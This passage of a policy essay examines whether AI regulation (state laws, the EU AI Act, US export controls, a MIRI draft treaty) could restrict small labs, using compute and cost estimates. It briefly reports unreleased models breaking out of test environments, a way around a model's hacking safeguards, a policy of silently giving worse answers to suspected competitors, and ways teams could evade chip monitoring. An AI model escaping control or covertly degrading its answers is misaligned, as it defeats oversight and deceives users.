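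Two frontier labs now spend about as much in a single year as Leonis's total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page gives a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

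Venture capital got newcomers to the frontier when getting there cost less. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and built it with investors' money. In 2023 its compute cost $433 million, which one large funding round could cover. At its latest rate, Anthropic spends about 90 times as much. The most recent newcomer to reach the frontier was xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It released Grok 4 two years later, after raising well over $10 billion.

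### The cost of a run and the cost of the research

The best-known figure for the cost of training a strong model is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is based on 2.788 million chip-hours at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure covered only the official training run, and not earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data, but many commentators took it as the cost of building the model. The figure also left out salaries. Buying the 2,048 chips, instead of renting them for two months, would have cost about $80 million at $40,000 each. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that the further training that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 had cost $294,000, not including the cost of V3.

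Frontier labs spend far more on research than on the final training runs of the models they release. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI analysis summarized by Longterm Wiki. About $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the research compute probably went to experiments and models it hadn't released. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's costs in 2025 totaled $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for inference.

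The cost of one frontier run is harder to estimate because the labs no longer disclose how much compute they use. A run the size of Grok 4 needs about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost $700 million at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour. Each year, the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold, while the computation a dollar buys has grown perhaps 1.4-fold. If both trends continued, one of the largest runs a year after Grok 4 would cost about $2.5 billion. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* also puts the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions, but gives no source.

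A billion-dollar round might pay for one training run of Grok 4's size, but not also for the experiments a lab needs to decide what to run. With the whole billion, a start-up could rent about 57,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. That is about a twentieth of the computing power Anthropic was using in December 2025.

### What the new labs have produced

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. SSI has probably raised more than any other lab in the table below, but the exact amount is uncertain. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. FutureSearch puts it at about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, although neither SSI nor Nvidia has disclosed the size of that investment.

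Other well-known researchers have followed. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Jeff Dean and three other senior AI researchers and engineers from Google founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). The chief executive of Mirendil, the start-up whose coding model came from one researcher directing AI agents, used to co-lead a team at Google DeepMind (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Flapping Airplanes, which is trying to train AI with less data and compute, reached a $6 billion valuation within a year of its founding (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*).

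| Lab | Money raised | Results so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | $7–8 billion since 2024 | no product by August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion in July 2025, then an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | a fine-tuning service and an open-weight model, Inkling |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion in December 2026 | reports more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops" |
| Mirendil | $200 million in June 2026 and $1 billion in November | a coding model, second to Kimi K3 on the company's own test |
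| Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion in October 2026 | no product |

None of these labs has publicly matched the frontier, though Thinking Machines has shown the most. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model that has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token, and says it is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". On a test in which people compare web apps without knowing which model built them, Inkling scored the same as Claude Opus 4.6 but below the newer Claude Fable 5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2. SSI is harder to judge because it publishes almost nothing and could have a strong model that outsiders haven't seen.

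Inkling also shows that the final training run can be a small part of a lab's budget. Its initial training covered 45 trillion tokens, which at six operations per weight per token took about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about twice as much as Kimi K2.5 and a 45th as much as Grok 4. Renting H100s at $2 an hour for this training would cost about $15 million, less than 1 percent of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines had raised a year earlier. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, but a lab with that much money could have afforded a bigger run. Thinking Machines' spending on staff, experiments and other products isn't public.

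SSI would find it expensive to compete with the frontier labs using their methods. It doesn't have millions of users to serve, so its funding should be compared with what those labs spend on research and training. These accounted for about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute costs in 2025. If the share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research and training compute in those three months. At that rate, all the money SSI has raised since 2024 would last about four months.

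The frontier labs can also draw on money that newcomers don't have. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI also traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the data centers that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders were evidently counting on future income, but Anthropic already had one of the best models and a fast-growing business, unlike a newcomer with no product. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, so Discovery Loop's entire round would pay for about 3 percent of one.

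New labs might not need to match this spending if they find a better method. Flapping Airplanes' investors are funding the search for one, and a billion dollars buys a lot of experiments on small models. But if the method works better at larger scale, the lab will need a bigger cluster to get the most out of it. SSI seems to have reached this stage. In July 2026 it announced that its research was "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

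### Small staffs and big computers

Many of these companies are small by headcount. SSI had ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion in 2024, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that Discovery Loop has a founding team of 43. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a lab with no product, whose figures of $1 billion and a $6 billion valuation match those of Flapping Airplanes.

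SSI's co-founder Daniel Levy described the company's approach as "a small, cracked team" operating "a big computer". A government looking for small groups that could compete with the frontier labs could therefore look for large computers rather than watch every group of a few dozen people.

The founders of new labs aren't typical programmers. Leonis compares the pricing of these labs to an auction for talent leaving the big companies. When a lab has no revenue or published results, investors look at who founded it and who has agreed to join. These founders bring practical knowledge that published papers leave out. A group of competent but unknown programmers can't expect the same terms, so venture capital is much less open to newcomers than the total invested suggests.

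### Whom the newcomers depend on

Much of the money comes from companies that already dominate AI hardware or cloud computing. Nvidia has invested in SSI, Thinking Machines, Mirendil and Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models. It also backs smaller newcomers such as Noeri, which Stanford professors launched with $110 million (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Google invested in Mirendil, and its parent, Alphabet, invested in SSI, which relied mainly on Google's AI chips until 2026.

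Newcomers also build on other developers' models. *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (箫雨, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines based Inkling's design on DeepSeek-V3 and used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The start-up Physical Superintelligence depends more directly on a frontier lab. In November 2026 it proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, with a proof its research system found on the third day of a run. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the system ran on a non-public Anthropic model. The company got a frontier result without training a frontier model, but Anthropic could have withheld access.

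Labs have already considered using this power against competitors. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticized it.

Still, newcomers' dependence on big companies doesn't mean those companies will keep them out. Nvidia wants more customers for its chips, and Google sells computing power to labs that compete with its own. A lab with money can also change suppliers, as SSI showed when it arranged to use Nvidia's chips after relying on Google's. One company's refusal would therefore be only an inconvenience, and a government that wanted to use this dependence to limit entry would have to bind all the major suppliers.

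### Finance as a point of control

Large investments are fairly easy to find, and big contracts leave records too. In the United States, a company that raises money under Regulation D, the usual exemption for private offerings, must file a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale. A securities filing by SpaceX, which took over xAI's data centers, revealed how much Anthropic was paying to rent computing power there, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year to Keep Claude Alive* (2026). The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

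Funding can also give regulators early warning. Thinking Machines released Inkling a year after its $2 billion round, and SSI raised its first $1 billion almost two years before Nvidia paid for the larger cluster. A regulator could have used that time to ask both labs what they planned to train. But a funding notice can't show what a lab plans to train, because the same billion dollars could pay for a general-purpose model, robotics or a cheaper way to make videos.

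Some developers don't need venture capital. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their profits. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with money from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, so someone tracking venture rounds would have missed the most important newcomer of that period. The Marin project runs on donated computing power, and Covenant-72B's participants earned cryptocurrency.

All of these developers still needed chips, so chip purchases and cloud contracts are better evidence of a large training run than investment is. DeepSeek's experience suggests that chips are also the tighter constraint. The company raised about $15 billion in November 2026 from investors including Tencent and China Mobile, according to Nexithon Technologies' *DeepSeek Closed a $15 Billion Round and Still Rations Tokens* (2026). That same month, it limited some uses of its chatbot because it didn't have enough computing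 capacity. Within days, the US government tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping one of its older lines to China. DeepSeek had more money than any newcomer in the table but couldn't freely spend it on compute.

These records would reveal little about a small team. Renting a hundred H100s for a hundred days costs about $480,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, which a wealthy individual could pay. To a cloud company, the team would look like thousands of other customers. Fine-tuning a downloaded model costs even less, and a team that does it on its own gaming cards doesn't need an investor or a cloud contract.

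The argument from venture capital therefore applies to well-connected start-ups with hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They can plausibly become follower labs, and as it gets cheaper to match older models, more of them will be able to reach a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to hold AI below such a level has to regulate these start-ups too, but it can find most of them through their funding and their chips.

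## Which developers do current laws and bills cover?

Governments could find most well-funded newcomers, but current laws place few requirements on them. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. All three laws apply only to developers that train very large models, and most of the duties apply only to companies that also have large revenues. The laws require developers to publish information and report dangerous incidents, and those in California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. None limits how capable a model may be.

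### The three state laws

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

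Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, including details such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. This applies whatever the developer's revenue, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

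Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, summarize their risk assessments with each release, and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if a model could help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's control.

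New York and Illinois copied most of this. The table uses the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) from before final passage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
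| Compute test | over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | the same | the same |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | over $500 million | the same | the same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | no | no | every year |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final version kept the 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the dates. The law firm thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in those states anyway.

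New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a license. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement, and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day if it doesn't file. But the statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither text gives officials grounds for rejecting a complete statement, so the requirement is closer to business registration than to licensing.

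### Who falls below the thresholds

Performing 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 29,000 H100s a hundred days at 40 percent of their top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million. A small team renting a hundred H100s for the same period would reach about a 290th of the threshold. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, though few could afford a run that large.

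Some start-ups with billion-dollar rounds could afford to train a model above the threshold, and for them the revenue test matters more. Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion or more but had no product by August 2026. If it trained such a model and used it only internally, it would have to report critical incidents and, under the California and Illinois laws, protect whistleblowers. It wouldn't need a safety plan, and it wouldn't have to publish a report on the model until it released the model. If it ignored its duties, the state couldn't fine it under the main penalty clause of any of the three laws, because those clauses cover only large frontier developers. In California, its employees could still sue over retaliation.

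New York nearly adopted a test based on spending rather than revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the RAISE Act originally applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it into line with California's law. A revenue test lets a rich lab with nothing to sell avoid the heavier duties, whereas a spending test would count investors' money too.

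A team that fine-tunes someone else's model probably stays outside these laws too. California counts both the original training and any later modifications toward a model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A team that downloads a huge model and adds 1 percent more training hasn't used that much itself. The definitions also don't mention the compute that went into a teacher model, so a developer that relies on distillation apparently has to count only its own training.

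As a result, the laws can treat similarly capable models very differently. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, training Grok 4 took about five times as much compute as the threshold, while training Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher, took about a 17th of the threshold.

California's legislators knowingly left some developers out. They wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further, arguing that frontier laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

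California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The definitions must stay focused on frontier developers and, for the heavier duties, on those that are also well resourced, so the compute threshold may well rise as training runs grow. A rising threshold would suit a law meant to monitor the leading developers, but it wouldn't keep AI below a fixed level of capability, because developers under the threshold would keep building more capable models.

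### Lower thresholds in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act sets very different duties for AI systems, which people use for particular purposes, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The rules for general-purpose models have no revenue test.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk". The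 provider of such a model must also notify the Commission, test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can place a model trained with less compute in this category because of its abilities or reach.

The table applies the European and American thresholds to the models and budgets discussed above. Most of the compute figures are estimates.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose model (10<sup>23</sup>) | EU systemic risk (10<sup>25</sup>) | US state laws (10<sup>26</sup>) |
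| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | below | below | below |
| A hundred H100s for a hundred days | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | above | below | below |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | above | below | below |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | above | below | below |
| Inkling, initial training | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | above | above | below |
| Llama 3 405B | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | above | above | below |
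| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | above | above | above |

At $2 per H100-hour, reaching the three thresholds would cost about $140,000, $14 million and $140 million. A small team could cross the lowest one, so the EU is an exception to the rule that AI laws don't cover small developers. The team wouldn't need to ask permission, though, and would have to do paperwork only if it put its model on the European market. The Act doesn't cover research and development before that point. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent.

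### Federal control over releases

The US federal government has no comparable statute. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

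One section of the order says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI models. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration couldn't have required such a license anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an existing power to issue an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That night, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had responded by turning the models off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks.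 Anthropic called the problem narrow. The law firm describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Access returned on July 1.

On June 26, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. It added that it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news", and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

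The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, on the law site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the framework a "de facto AI model licensing system" and says it isn't clear which models it covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which argues that companies can't treat the process as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. That center is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), written in June for the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the order as establishing an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

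OpenAI built GPT-5.6 without asking the government, which then controlled who could use it, so "licensing" fairly describes the model's public release but not its development. The government didn't tell Anthropic to stop training models either. Export controls could still slow development indirectly, since American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, and a lab that can't sell a model loses income it could have spent on the next one. But the export controls directive to Anthropic is secret, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it required of the company's own staff.

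This system would also be a poor way to control small teams. The order sets no minimum compute or revenue, so a small team's model could qualify as a covered frontier model if it were good enough at hacking. But the process begins when a developer contacts the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage even among big companies if some decline to take part.

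The government could make Anthropic withdraw its models because people used them through services that Anthropic controlled. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights. The government could try to require a license before publication, though it is unclear whether the US Constitution protects weights as speech. A Chinese lab wouldn't need an American license to publish its own weights at home. RANE, a risk analysis company, warns that restricting American models could help Chinese competitors sell theirs.

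### A bill that would cover everyone

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much broader bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules in place (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The sponsors had not yet released the full text, and it was unclear how much support the bill would get (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

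*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, has no compute or revenue test. It says "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty". A new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

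The summary defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The other covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The announcement instead refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence. It also describes a ban on systems with dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands, whereas in the summary the agency would supervise the removal of those abilities.

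The difference between "match" and "surpass" could decide whether the ban applies to products already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If Brockman was right, Astra might already have met the summary's definition. The scope of the pause is even less clear, because neither document defines "advanced" AI development, so a small team couldn't tell whether it would have to stop.

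A definition based on capability wouldn't become outdated when better methods allow someone to build an equally capable model with less compute, and a developer couldn't avoid it by distilling another lab's model. But capabilities are hard to predict, and somebody has to test the model to find out what it can do. An agency could demand access to OpenAI's models, but it couldn't test a model it had never heard of. By contrast, a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, and outsiders can look for signs of a large run in chip orders, electricity use and cloud contracts. California tells its Department of Technology to consider both whether developers can know in advance if the law covers them and whether anyone else can check.

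The ban would have to rely mostly on deterrence to stop developers the authorities don't know about. Police don't search every garage for homemade explosives, but the risk of prison still deters most people from making them. A team member might also report the project, though this is less likely in a small group of friends than in a large company. Deterrence works less well on people who don't expect to break the law. A team might wrongly believe that its model will fall short of human abilities, and the summary doesn't say whether prosecutors would have to prove that the team knew otherwise.

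The makers might also be discovered if they sell access to the model or use it for hacking. By then, the model would already exist, and if they had published the weights, the agency couldn't be sure of destroying every copy.

So the agency would probably look for large concentrations of chips, even though the bill's definition doesn't mention them. That would be a reasonable way to find violators as long as building the banned systems takes thousands of chips, and no small team appears able to train a frontier model from scratch today. The "easily modified" clause would be harder to enforce, because a small team could fine-tune a powerful open-weight model on hardware that wouldn't stand out. The agency would therefore need to stop the large developer from publishing the model. Some proposed treaties set compute thresholds far below those in current laws to catch smaller training runs as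 well.

### An agreement among the leading labs

After several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

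An agreement like this needs a measure that every lab can apply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the power of the model's loss, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. A loss of 1.7 gives a perplexity of about 5.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would account for better methods as well as bigger training runs.

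Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push labs toward more reinforcement learning. This last objection is strong, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Two labs could stay within the same perplexity limit while one built a far more capable model.

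Even with a perfect measure, the agreement would bind only the labs that joined it. Moonshot and DeepSeek could ignore it, and so could Safe Superintelligence or any other newcomer. Follower labs have recently taken between three and ten months to match the leaders' public models. They might slow down once they had no better model to learn from, but they could probably still reach the level where the leaders had stopped. If one of them then published its model's weights, small teams would have that capability too.

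## What would a restriction on small teams have to control?

An agreement among the leading labs would leave everyone else free to carry on, so people who want AI development to stop everywhere have drafted treaties between governments instead. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. It contains fifteen articles and the reasons for them. The United States and China would lead a coalition that most other countries would eventually join. The coalition would stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but would let people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They acknowledge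 that governments aren't yet willing to sign such a treaty.

The draft restricts teams based on how much compute they use, how many chips they keep together and what they research. Unlike the American state laws, it has no revenue test.

### Limits on training

The draft sets three compute thresholds. The costs below assume H100s at $2 an hour, running at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Training run | Rule | Cost | Past models of this size |
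| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | no report or approval | up to $14,000 | GPT-2 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | report, approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million | GPT-3, Pluralis-8B, Covenant-72B |
| Over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | banned | over $1.4 million | Kimi K2.5, Llama 3 405B, Grok 4 |
| Over 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model | banned | over $140,000 | probably DeepSeek R1 |

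The ban on new models starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. A small team that rented a hundred H100s for a hundred days would stay below that limit but would still need permission. Its government would have to report the run in advance and hand over the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present at the data center and approve the run in writing. The team could use only training methods from an approved list, and the coalition's technical agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The agency could make exceptions, even above the limit, for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other work that it considered safe.

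Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. So they set a compute limit slightly below what was used to train the best open models of mid-2025, to leave a margin for better methods.

The separate limit on further training deals with models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those weights, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications to them. The limit is low enough to affect a well-funded small team. At the prices above, the $294,000 DeepSeek spent turning V3 into R1 would buy about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, twice the limit. DeepSeek may have used less compute than that, because reinforcement learning tends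 to use chips less efficiently.

### Finding and watching the chips

A government can't enforce a compute limit on hardware it doesn't know about. The draft therefore requires owners to register every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are networked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same job. A network of home computers that trained a model together could therefore be a covered cluster even if nobody owned more than one graphics card. Pluralis-8B's pool of about 105 cards would have exceeded the 16-H100 threshold.

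Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Matching sixteen H100s would take about 75 RTX 5090s, so the rule wouldn't affect ordinary gamers.

Large data centers could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, but an appendix expects this to take much longer for the smallest:

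| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | When governments should have found them all |
| --- | --- |
| over 10,000 | day 1 |
| over 1,000 | day 10 |
| over 100 | day 100 |
| over 16 | 2 years |

Investigators can find the largest sites from their electricity use and satellite images. To find smaller ones, they would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and undercover operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues say that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The draft is therefore least reliable for clusters of the size that small teams use, though most of the world's AI computing power is in clusters that are much easier to find.

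New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. The coalition would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data center, and any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. It could also cap the number of chips made each year. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but the draft doesn't require anyone to register an individual chip.

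Inspectors would then have to check what the registered chips were doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so one option is to fit slow network cables, which would let a data center run existing models but make training a new one impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn the chips off. Much of this technology is at the design stage. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centers quickly. Monitoring could fail if owners hid chips or tampered with the equipment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that current chips may not be secure enough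 against well-resourced states.

### What sixteen chips can do

A team could legally keep 16 H100s without telling anyone. At 16-bit precision each has a top speed of 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so at 40 percent of that speed the cluster performs

16 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second,

or about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per year. It would take five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues get two years by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, and 50 percent of top speed. They describe a secret run of that length as somewhat impractical. But at the slower speed, the same cluster would pass the 10<sup>22</sup> reporting threshold in 18 days and the limit on further training in six months. A team willing to break the law could therefore modify an existing model more than the draft allows, using hardware it didn't have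 to declare.

Better methods would make the cluster more useful every year. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 2,500 times as much as the cluster can do in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a year on 16 H100s will be enough to match Grok 4 after

*t* = ln(2,500) / ln(*g*)

years. The table uses the range of estimates for *g* and counts from 2025. Its last column does the same for an imaginary model that would have taken a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4.

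| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis for the estimate | Years to match Grok 4 | Years to match a model a hundred times as costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's small models | 17 | 28 |
| 3-fold | historical average used by Scher and colleagues | 7 | 11 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for all training | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's final estimate for catching up | 2.6 | 4.1 |
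| 60-fold | the highest estimate Barnett cites | 1.9 | 3 |

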